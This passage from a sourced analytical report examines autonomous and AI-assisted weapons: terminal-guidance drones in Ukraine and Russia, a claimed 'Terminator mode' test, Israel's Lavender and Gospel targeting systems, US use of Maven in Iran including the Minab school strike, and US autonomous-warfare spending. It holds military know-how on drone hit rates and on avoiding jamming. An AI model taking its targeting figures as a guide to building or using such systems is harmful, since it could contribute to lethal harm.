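The human decision therefore moves from the last second of the dive to the moment the drone locks onto its target, and eventually to before take-off. Each change solves a practical problem for the crew, so people can make it without being in favour of autonomous weapons.

Jamming of satellite navigation led to a different kind of autonomy in long-range drones, which have to cross a strip of jammers about 60 kilometres wide along the Russian border. Some of these drones find their position by comparing sensor readings with stored satellite images and terrain data. The Lyutyi, reportedly responsible for up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, could fly parts of its route on its own when CSIS examined it, but operators mainly flew the final approach by hand. The software helped the drone reach a target that analysts had already chosen and described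 in a plan of 15 to 20 pages.

### A cable instead of software

Drones can also avoid jamming without autonomy. A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin glass cable that carries its video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam and the pilot keeps control until impact. Armies have similarly guided missiles by wire for decades.

Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones in large numbers, starting in mid-2024. The Institute for the Study of War thinks Russian developers probably hoped to gain an advantage without waiting for image recognition to mature. By mid-2025, Ukraine was racing to match Russian production, and a Ukrainian company commander said Ukrainian forces were concentrating on fibre-optic drones.

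Jamming did not force either army to take the pilot out of the final approach, because pilots could steer drones through a cable instead of a radio link. The cable arguably gives better human control, but it has practical limits. The drone can fly no farther than its cable, which adds weight and can snag, and every drone still needs its own pilot.

Autonomy also has advantages that don't depend on jamming, and the shortage of pilots explains much of the continued interest in it. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and Rubicon, a Russian drone centre, has made killing Ukrainian drone operators a priority. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, based on more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts, reports hopes that autonomous drones would let crews launch from farther away and let one operator direct several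 strikes at once. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in half an hour to a day, while ordinary FPV flying takes extensive practice.

### What terminal guidance does to the hit rate

CSIS estimates that ordinary FPV attacks succeed around 10 to 20 percent of the time, while attacks with autonomous navigation on the final approach succeed around 70 to 80 percent of the time. Units that used to need eight or nine drones per target can often achieve their aim with one or two.

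These estimates come from people who use or sell the systems, and the benefit depends on the pilot. Elsewhere in the study, operators put the success rate of most cheap FPV missions at 10 to 15 percent, but say that highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 percent. For a skilled pilot, the software may only double the rate. The study also says that the software makes success "three to four times" more likely, but this fits only a starting rate at the top of the 10 to 20 percent range, and between the midpoints, 15 and 75 percent, the increase is fivefold. A hit here means that the drone lands within what operators call a reasonable radius, so it will probably strike the tank, but not necessarily where the armour is weak.

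If each drone hits with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n drones hits is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 15 percent, a unit that wants to be 90 percent sure of at least one hit needs fifteen drones, which give a 91.3 percent chance, while fourteen give 89.7 percent. At 75 percent it needs two, which give 93.75 percent. Sending eight or nine drones, as units used to do, also makes sense on this calculation, because at 15 percent each they give a 73 to 77 percent chance of at least one hit, about the same as a single drone with terminal guidance.

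The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a jammer that stops one drone will probably stop the next. In an extreme case, four out of five targets have a jammer that defeats every unguided drone, and each drone sent at the fifth target hits 75 percent of the time. The average hit rate is still 15 percent, but no number of drones will raise the chance of destroying a randomly chosen target above 20 percent. An attacker who sent the calculated fifteen drones at each target would waste most of them. Guided drones have a similar weakness, since a camouflage net that fools one may well fool the next, which runs a copy of the same software.

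On either assumption, a $50 to $100 module that saves several drones per target is a bargain, which helps explain why armies wanted it. But they had few in 2024. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, equal to about half of one percent of the nearly two million drones of all kinds that its industry built.

### From trials in 2024 to mass use in 2026

The Institute for the Study of War, which tracks the fighting daily, concluded on 2 June 2025 that neither side had yet used AI drones at scale. It cited a January 2024 video in which a Russian Lancet-3 loitering munition locks onto an armoured vehicle, then swerves at the last minute and hits a pile of debris. It also cited a Ukrainian manufacturer that, after almost two years of testing, called the technology "raw" in May 2025. The manufacturer said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets 500 metres away, whereas CSIS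 had reported an average recognition range of one kilometre in combat. Both figures may be correct for different cameras and targets.

Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates the large-scale use of AI terminal guidance to 2025 for short-range FPV drones and 2026 for mid-range drones. The mid-range drones are fixed-wing aircraft that relentlessly attacked Russian supply convoys from spring 2026. They strike well behind the front, too far for a cable and often too far for a dependable radio link.

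The best-known of these drones is the Hornet, a loitering munition made by the American company Perennial Autonomy, with a range of more than 200 kilometres. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026), an article for the defence publisher Janes, cites a defence source who said on 2 September that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 Hornets in three months. That is about 110 a day, and the total matches the number of AI-enhanced drones Ukraine set out to buy in 2024. The source said most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. One unnamed source is weak evidence for such a precise figure, although other accounts of the campaign also describe heavy use.

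Whether these strikes were autonomous in the Geneva sense is less clear. Janes's reference book describes the Hornet's optical system as capable of "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets". If this is right, the Hornet is able to attack on its own, even if crews do not use it that way, and the characterization that states agreed in September 2026 would cover it. Accounts of how the drones are used are less definite. The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) credits the mid-range drones with "autonomous terminal lock guidance", but a person could still choose the target before the drone locks on. The Straits Times' *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), an opinion column, says that Hornets struck supply routes in June "all without human intervention". This is a stronger claim than Janes makes, and the column's description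 of drones programmed to lock onto targets does not establish who selected the targets.

A Russian security source quoted by the state news agency TASS, whom Rozouvan also cites, said that most Ukrainian drones fly to their targets on pre-programmed routes, while operators still control some of those sent against valuable targets. A pre-programmed route is autonomy in flight, so this does not confirm autonomous attacks, though it is sometimes read that way. Daniel Thomas (2026) reports in *Ukraine planned 1,000 AI-guided drones a night to shut Moscow airports* that two anonymous sources told The Atlantic about a far larger plan, using drones that could identify targets despite jamming. A Ukrainian presidential official denied that the project existed, and preparations reportedly stopped in July 2026.

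There is reason to worry about the Hornet even if it is not fully autonomous. Much of the traffic on a supply road is trucks and vans, and image recognition can tell a van from a tank far more easily than it can tell an army van from a civilian one. Under humanitarian law, the difference depends on how the vehicle is being used, which may not be clear from its shape. An operator who watches the road for several minutes may notice how a vehicle is being used, but one who approves a box that the software has drawn around it is less likely to.

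The recognition software is also not very reliable. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told The Strategist that the software analysing drone video in Ukraine's battle-management system detects about 70 percent of enemy equipment, in about 2.2 seconds. The figure does not cover false alarms, which would be a greater danger to civilians than missed targets. An officer of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly missed targets that good pilots spotted. Russia has also made recognition harder by repainting its aircraft and laying tyres on them, so they no longer match the images stored in a drone.

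### What Russia has fielded

Russia has followed a similar course. It began using image recognition on the Lancet-3 in the second half of 2023, and in May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target its operator has designated. The Strategist reports that, according to the Ukrainian drone specialist Serhii Beskrestnov, by August 2026 Russia was extensively deploying new versions of the Geran and Molniya strike drones that used onboard AI to recognise targets and steer the final approach. Beskrestnov's account comes from the opposing side, but Ukrainian specialists can examine the weapons Russia fires at them.

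The new Russian drones also relay signals for one another, an arrangement called mesh networking, to keep the operator connected despite jamming. Russia combines this with onboard recognition, which suggests that its engineers want the software even when the drone has a link.

One Russian drone may already meet the Geneva definition of an autonomous weapon. According to reports that the Institute for the Study of War collected, it finds, classifies and selects its targets, and no operator has to authorise the strike. In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert observed six of these drones flying as a group, with wings in different colours so that they could recognise one another. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day, in groups of two to six.

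If those reports are accurate, Russia was using autonomous weapons every day in the spring of 2025, on a larger scale than anything claimed for Ukraine at the time. But the institute considered the autonomy of such systems unproven. Kateryna Stepanenko, its Russia researcher, later told Euromaidan Press that Russian operators still choose the target and that "the automatic decision-making component is still missing". In the same article, a developer for Ukraine's National Guard who uses the name Walrus said that both sides already have the capability but do not use it widely. His account seems closer to the truth than the article's headline that killer robots do not exist yet, at least under the definition that states now share.

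### The "Terminator mode" test

In June 2026 New Scientist reported a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, that drones had killed people with nobody controlling them. He spoke to the magazine at a Ukrainian embassy press event in London. According to SOFX's retelling, *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026), Ukraine once sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which software found and attacked targets. The drones had no radio link and sent back no video. Crews later flew piloted drones over the area, and Kokhanovskyy gave the result as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". He said it was a test and that Ukraine never used the mode more widely.

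This is better evidence of autonomous use than anything from Libya or Nagorno-Karabakh, because a named person from the side that launched the drones says which mode they were in. The evidence that they killed anyone is weaker, because nobody recorded the drones hitting anyone and the people who inspected the area inferred the cause from what they found. Artillery or other drones near the front line could also explain a dead soldier and a burnt truck. The retellings include no unit, date or second witness, and no statement that Kokhanovskyy witnessed the test himself. Even by his account, the ten drones destroyed at most a few targets, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that "everything it sees will be killed".

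The timing is also uncertain. Two years before June 2026 would be mid-2024, and Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) gives 2024 as the year. But SOFX places the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and Ukraine's counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in the summer of 2023. By mid-2024, Russia was the attacker at Chasiv Yar. A 2023 date would make the test less plausible, since onboard recognition was barely beginning to appear at the front that year.

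Kokhanovskyy sells drones and told New Scientist that he "would love to operate without that restriction", meaning Ukraine's ban on such attacks, so a successful test helps his argument. But the story was awkward for the government whose embassy was hosting him, and the defence ministry did not comment. On balance, a test of this kind probably happened, and it may have killed people.

Later accounts dropped much of this doubt. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), published two days after the story broke, said that the manufacturer had "confirmed" the killings, though it added "if true". In August, the same journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) was more careful and noted that Kyiv had not confirmed the test. In November, three days before the Review Conference opened in Geneva, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) told delegates as fact, in *AI Is Killing Autonomously.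 Time for New Rules*, that a swarm had killed at least two combatants, where the earlier figure had been "a couple".

The same essay says that machines of this kind killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. It links to a Guardian briefing about Russian developers who used AI to build software for attack drones. But programmers can use AI to write ordinary guidance software, so the briefing does not by itself show that a drone chose its own victims.

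The supposed test is compatible with two later assessments that found little or no use of autonomous drones. A CSIS study found that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield", and the Institute for the Study of War cited it at the beginning of June 2025 in its own assessment that AI drones were not in use at scale. Ten drones used on one day, and not mentioned in public for two years, would not have changed the general practice that both described. CSIS also defined autonomy strictly, as the ability to accomplish goals with little supervision in complex and unpredictable conditions. A quadcopter doesn't need that much autonomy to attack any truck-shaped object in a field. Both assessments predate the mass use of the Hornet, so they are poor evidence about 2026.

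Accounts differ on why Ukraine did not repeat the test. *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, an article on the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, reports Kokhanovskyy's explanation that existing restrictions held the project back. According to Tom's Hardware, an academic whom New Scientist consulted thought instead that the test must have shown that drones are more effective with a human in the loop. The ten drones accounted for only a couple of soldiers and one truck, which may support the academic's view.

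### What Ukraine's rule on human approval says

Accounts of the test agree that Ukraine forbids such attacks, but they describe the ban differently. According to SOFX, regulations require a person to verify the target before any strike. The August article in Small Wars Journal says Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception. dev.ua, which attributes its information to defence-industry sources in New Scientist, describes a ban on AI in the final stage of attacks on enemy personnel. None of the three names a law or an order.

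The Small Wars Journal version of the rule can't be literally correct, because Ukraine uses terminal guidance, which is AI in the final stage, on thousands of drones. The accounts are consistent if the rule forbids software to select people as targets without approval but allows it to steer towards a target that someone has approved. It is unclear whether the rule also covers vehicles. dev.ua mentions reports from 2023 that Ukrainian drones had found and attacked vehicles without human help, which a ban covering only people would permit. Autonomous drones that intercept other drones raise even fewer objections, and Ukrainian companies openly advertise them.

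The most detailed written guidance is Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026), a booklet from a Swiss humanitarian organisation. Two of its four authors are legal officers in the command of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, and the defence ministry's legal department advised them. The guidelines require meaningful human control over attacks with autonomous systems, both when the target is selected and when it is engaged. In a checklist for crews, the operator "retains final decision on engagement". Commanders should use autonomous systems only where they know how many civilians are present, can monitor the situation continuously and can intervene. The "Terminator" test would have failed the last two conditions because there was no link to the drones.

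But the guidelines only recommend that soldiers study and apply them. They create no new offence for those who don't, although violations of humanitarian law remain crimes under existing Ukrainian law. They are also hard to reconcile with the technology. They define an autonomous system much as the Geneva talks do, by the absence of human intervention, and then require human control over it. If such a system loses its link, it should return, shut down or neutralise itself. Terminal guidance is meant to let a drone continue its attack instead. The clause doesn't apply to a drone whose pilot has marked the target, because the guidelines do not count it as autonomous. Another clause, which covers all drones, says crews should keep watching during the attack so that they can suspend it, but they can't do this once jamming has cut their link.

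In 2026 the government loosened other constraints on military AI. On 12 March the cabinet adopted Resolution 310, which gives developers access to defence-ministry software to train and test their models, according to the law firm Asters. UNN's *The Cabinet of Ministers allowed training AI for drones on combat data* quotes Fedorov, then the minister, as saying that the government's task was to increase the autonomy of drones. The resolution covers data and software but does not specify who approves an attack. Tom's Hardware reports that officials at the London event in June described talks between the government and defence companies about relaxing the ban itself. No amendment has become public. In October, Ukrainian soldiers still said that people decide whether to attack, according to Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026).

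Even so, the human decision to attack is changing. In *Знайшов – уразив* ("Found it, hit it"), Martyshchenko's report for Radio Svoboda, a soldier was delighted that the AI detects a target from a kilometre away and marks it with a square when the pilot may not see it at all. A pilot who cannot see the target relies on the software when approving it. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine’s Frontline* describes the same problem at a larger scale, with people formally approving attacks that come faster than a person can react, against more targets than any operator can review.

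## When people approve targets that software proposes, in Gaza and Iran

A Ukrainian pilot who approves a square on a screen at least has a live picture of the area. In Gaza, officers reportedly approved people and buildings as targets from software-generated lists, without having to look at the intelligence behind each entry. In Iran, US commanders used software that proposed targets and suggested how to strike them. The bombs and missiles were ordinary.

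Such programs are AI decision-support systems. They may select targets in some sense, but they cannot engage them. They fall outside the Geneva definition of an autonomous weapon because people order the attacks. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four Israeli tools of this kind and agreed that none was an autonomous weapon.

### When approval becomes nominal

Approval is nominal if the reviewer would have approved the target whether or not it was lawful. Outsiders can rarely test this directly, but they can ask how long the reviewer had to decide, what the reviewer could see besides the software's conclusion, and what would have happened if the reviewer had refused.

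In twenty seconds, an officer can listen to a voice recording but cannot read a file of intercepted messages. More time helps only if the officer has independent information. If a second database copies its entries from the first, an officer could compare them for an hour and find nothing wrong. The officer must also be realistically able to reject a target, and a commander who demands more targets gives the officer a reason to approve doubtful ones.

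Even without such pressure, people tend to trust a machine that is usually right. Human Rights Watch cites studies of this tendency, called automation bias, in which people kept relying on automated outputs despite contradictory information. Careful reviewers would approve most proposals from good software, so a high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. An army could test how careful its reviewers are by adding known errors to the list of proposed targets and counting how many they reject.

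### The Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli system called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures to attack. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, described the system, drawing on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had told an Israeli newspaper that the military's AI-based targeting machine generated 100 new targets a day during the May 2021 war, whereas the army had at times produced 50 a year in Gaza.

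The military said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or about 430 a day. In 2014 it had struck roughly 100 to 120 a day. The army had also relaxed its limits on civilian deaths, so the Gospel was not the only reason for the increase. A source from the unit that prepares targets said staff had no time to examine each target in depth and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced.

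Lavender marks people instead of buildings. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), also for +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting. They said the software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned from data on known members, then looked for similar characteristics in the rest of the population. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, lists characteristics that a similar machine could use, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

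Human Rights Watch thinks the method is probably positive-unlabelled learning, in which the training data covers some people labelled as militants and many others with no label, who may be militants or civilians. The software learns to recognise people who resemble suspected militants, but has no confirmed civilians to compare them with. Any mistakes in the labels also affect its results. One of Abraham's sources said the training data included civil defence workers, which would make the software more likely to mark other civilians with similar patterns of communication.

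Someone has to choose the threshold score above which a person counts as a target. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak, but the number changed with the threshold. On days without enough targets, officers lowered the threshold. "They really shouted at us," B. said of the pressure to find more.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then reportedly allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without checking the underlying intelligence. B. spent about twenty seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This check could not catch cases where Lavender had marked the wrong man. B. said a common error occurred when a militant had given his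 phone to a son, a brother or a stranger.

Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home, where the air force then bombed them, usually at night. Two sources said the army allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. B. said every strike still needed an assessment of civilian harm, but that in the first week officers "didn't really count people" in each house.

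That assessment could also depend on software. Human Rights Watch describes an Israeli system that tracked mobile phones to estimate how many residents remained in each of 620 blocks. With little electricity and a damaged network, an inactive phone was poor evidence that its owner had left. In June 2025, +972 Magazine reported that the army was relying on an algorithm it knew to be inaccurate when it declared neighbourhoods clear of residents before bombing them.

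If the officers' account is accurate, approval of Lavender's targets was a formality in the early weeks. The reviewer had a few seconds for each target, looked at almost nothing beyond the software's result and was under pressure to approve more.

### How far the testimony holds up

The Israeli military rejects this account. In its published reply to the Guardian, it calls Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and denies using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It says analysts must examine each target independently and officers assess the expected civilian harm for each strike.

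The denial of any predictive system is hard to believe, because in February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200 presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The officer also said that people make the final decisions.

The denial about human review is harder to judge. The military describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did, so both accounts could be true. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

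The six officers spoke anonymously, and Fortune (2024) could not verify their account. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can fully assess the claims without access to the systems. Still, the officers had first-hand experience, and several described their own part in strikes that killed civilians. Some defended the system, including B., who had more trust in it than in a soldier who had just lost a friend.

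Their accounts are not fully consistent. The army reportedly gave blanket approval for Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. But in a later part of the investigation, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, an officer called E. says mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. If both are right, the army hardly used the blanket approval. Another source said the tracking programs took in tens of thousands of names a few weeks later, which suggests the practice lasted longer than E. remembered.

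The error rate is also less certain than it looks. A sample of several hundred is large enough to estimate the rate to within a few percentage points, but the result applies only to the threshold in use when the staff drew the sample. Lowering the threshold would normally add weaker matches. Ninety percent of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list would be 33,300, but Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. The 90 percent figure could be right only if the list included at least 3,300 Islamic Jihad members, or if the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly than it did for its estimate.

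It is well established that Israel used software to rate people as suspected militants. The evidence for the twenty-second review is credible testimony, but it covers only some officers in some weeks. No one outside the military knows how many of the 37,000 people it attacked, and the number who died because of Lavender's mistakes is unknown.

### Drones over Gaza

Israel has also flown remotely piloted armed drones over Gaza for years, and during this war residents have described small quadcopters that shoot at people or drop explosives. As with the Kargu-2, witnesses cannot tell whether a person or the software chose the target, so these reports are very weak evidence that the drones were autonomous.

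Campaigners do not make much of a case for autonomous drones being used in Gaza either, though a clear example would help them. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) gives Ukraine as a place where autonomous weapons are reaching the battlefield, but lists Gaza with Iran as an example of harm linked to "military AI more broadly". Autonomous attacks in Gaza are not shown by the standard applied earlier to Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh.

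### How a larger caseload multiplies mistakes

Suppose software proposes N targets a day, a share e of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a share c of the wrong ones. The reviewers then approve N × e × (1 − c) wrong targets a day.

A hypothetical team of ten analysts, each working eight hours a day, could spend 48 minutes on each proposal if it received 100 a day, and just under five minutes if it received 1,000. At twenty seconds each, a single analyst could get through all 1,000 before the end of a shift. The table uses invented figures for the share of wrong proposals that reviewers catch: 80 percent in 48 minutes, 30 percent in five minutes and 5 percent in twenty seconds. It is reasonable to expect that reviewers catch fewer errors when they have less time.

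| Proposals a day | Share wrong | Time for each | Share of errors caught | Wrong approvals a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 48 minutes | 80% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 5 minutes | 30% | 70 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 5 minutes | 30% | 35 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 20 seconds | 5% | 95 |

Ten times as many proposals lead to 35 times as many wrong approvals, because the same people check each one less well. Halving the software's error rate offsets only part of this. The army could hire ten times as many analysts and keep the 48 minutes for each check, which would bring wrong approvals down to 20 a day. But it would then lose much of the labour saving that made the software attractive.

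The formula also holds only if reviewers can recognise an error. If an error comes from an outdated record that the reviewers also consult, they will almost never catch it, however long they take. This may have happened in Iran.

### US targeting in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. On 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed that American forces were using AI, but he did not name a system. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reports that he said the tools could cut hours or days of work to seconds, and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

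Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications on one map. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it also proposes which unit should strike and with what munition. A commander can then find a target and order the attack on the same system.

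Reports of the part played by Claude, a general-purpose AI model made by Anthropic, rely on anonymous sources. A Washington Post report reprinted in The News said Claude was embedded in Maven, citing three people familiar with the system. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a passage saying that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

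The scale is better documented. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven. The White House counted more than 13,000 in 38 days, about 340 a day. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, says Maven supported almost all of 13,500 strikes. "Supported" could mean anything from proposing a target to displaying it on a map.

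These figures don't show how carefully people reviewed the targets. Planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets long before the war, and neither the number of reviewers nor the time they spent is public. Officials openly confirm the use of AI for Iran, but no reviewer has described the approvals in as much detail as the Israeli officers did.

The most closely examined strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab on the first day. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, while Iranian state media gave at least 175. The school had once been part of a military base. The Washington Post reported that the building was on an American target list and that someone may have mistaken it for a military site (carried in the Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, 2026). On 11 March, officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably human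 error and unlikely to be new technology.

Later reports described a larger role for AI. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review who blamed old satellite images, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, summarised these findings, but its headline mentions only AI as a cause. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, told a conference in October that a human probably made the final decision.

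Human error and overreliance on AI are compatible explanations. If nobody had updated the building's record, Maven could have proposed the building as a target because of that record, and an officer could have approved it after consulting the same record. The officer would then have had no independent information about the school, and would have needed a recent photograph or an analyst whose job was to look for one.

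Central Command has since tightened its procedures and now uses AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This could help if the new software compares old records with recent images, but not if it relies on the same old records as the software that proposes targets.

Former officials said in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Israel and the United States both say their tools improve precision, and better software might in principle spare civilians. But *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the first US experiments with Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm.

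### Whether a treaty on autonomous weapons should cover this

Stop Killer Robots cites the harm in Gaza and Iran as a reason for urgency, but the treaty it asks for would not have applied to Lavender or Maven. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons could encourage nominal approval, because an army could stay outside its rules by having an officer click on each name. The September 2026 definition covers drones with a latent capability to attack alone, even if an officer approves each target, but it does not cover ordinary bombs dropped on targets from a list that software proposed.

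There are practical reasons to keep the treaty narrow. Armies have used databases to choose targets for decades, and it is hard to say when a search tool becomes a decision-support system. States took until 2026 to agree on a description of autonomous weapons, and they would probably need years more to agree on that distinction. Intelligence agencies would also resist any inspection of their software.

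Those who consider new rules unnecessary reply that humanitarian law already covers attacks of this kind, whatever software the attacker used. Human Rights Watch agrees that the law applies, and says that forces violate it and may commit war crimes if they act on Lavender's recommendations without enough scrutiny and harm civilians as a result. Lawyers have also readily applied existing law to the Minab strike. Orenstein (2026) did so within a month, in *When Intelligence Fails*, and Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) did so in November with more evidence, in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*. The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, even though the role of AI remained unresolved.

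This answers the claim that there is a legal vacuum, but the existing duties are general. An attacker must do what is feasible to verify a target. The law sets no minimum time or number of independent sources for this. It also judges commanders on the information they had before the strike, as the Israeli military points out, and this can favour an army whose software shows its officers very little. An army should not be able to call a longer review infeasible merely because it wanted more targets, but a court would need logs and testimony to show that this was the reason, and the attacker holds both. The Pentagon has not published its review of Minab.

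Governments could write more specific rules into their own military manuals without waiting for a treaty. In its news release *Gaza*, Human Rights Watch proposed that no targeting decision should rest solely on a machine-learning tool's recommendation. The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary calls for a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. The manuals could include either proposal, along with a minimum standard for independent information.

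The argument that existing law is enough applies equally to autonomous weapons, since the Geneva experts agreed in 2017 that humanitarian law covers them in full. The obvious reason to want new rules for the Harpy but not for Lavender is that with Lavender a person can still apply the law before each attack, but an officer with twenty seconds and a voice recording can hardly do that.

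## How military investment created interests in continued use

Once a government has bought thousands of autonomous weapons and built units around them, it gives up much more by agreeing to limit them than it would have before it owned any. The United States is the easiest case to follow because it publishes more about this spending than most countries do and has the best-known national policy on autonomous weapons.

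### What a government stands to lose

Sunk cost is money that a government has already spent and cannot get back. Strictly, it shouldn't affect whether the government accepts a limit on its weapons. That decision should depend on how useful the weapons would still be. Suppose an army has spent $1 billion developing a drone and owns a stock that would cost $3 billion to replace with missiles that do the same job. A ban on the drone would cost the army $3 billion, because the development money is gone either way. If a treaty only required the army to disable the mode in which the drone picks its own targets, most of the stock would keep its value and the loss would be much smaller. Officials don't always reason like this. A minister who defended the development spending in parliament may fight hard to avoid scrapping the drone.

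Armies also build their plans, training and units around a weapon and let the alternatives run down. An army that has turned half its artillery crews into drone crews can't rebuild the artillery in a month, so a limit on drones would weaken its ability to fight as well as waste the money it spent on them.

Suppliers would lose orders under a limit, which gives them a reason to lobby against it. Kokhanovskyy, the Ukrainian drone maker who described the "Terminator" test, openly opposed Ukraine's ban, telling journalists he would love to work without it. But suppliers differ, and the AI company Anthropic refused to give up its contract limits on fully autonomous weapons. Governments also have an interest in exporting weapons, even ones their own forces could do without, because foreign orders spread development costs and keep factories open between domestic orders.

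Fear of a rival's programme can make a government see a limit as a disadvantage before it has spent anything on its own. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, reports that senior defence officials have said the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. The same fear could also lead a government to support a treaty, since it would no longer have that reason to build the weapons if its rival obeyed the limit. But it would need a way to check that the rival was complying, and investigators in Libya could not establish which mode a drone was in even after the attack.

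### American programmes from Replicator to a new command

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, mainly to offset China's advantage in numbers. The Pentagon planned to spend about $1 billion on it over two years. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023), an Associated Press report, warned of immense technical and staffing problems. According to press reports, only hundreds of systems had been delivered by the August 2025 deadline.

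Despite the shortfall, the Pentagon sought far more money for Replicator's work, which passed to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The group had received about $226 million before the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for it in the 2027 budget, about 240 times as much. These figures come from the law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts, which puts all the drone and counter-drone lines in the request at close to $74 billion. Pentagon officials called this the largest investment in such technologies in American history, though Congress can still cut the request.

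In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put a single new manager in charge of all the services' uncrewed ground vehicles and small uncrewed aircraft, and almost all their uncrewed sea vessels, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Hegseth's memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, also gave the manager oversight of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and its funding.

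In April, Hegseth told a House committee that a "sub-unified" command for autonomous warfare, meaning one under an existing command, was coming. By 30 September the plan had become a full command with some of the powers of a military service, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The next day the Army received an order to set up its own Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, according to *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026). The other services will add components too, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

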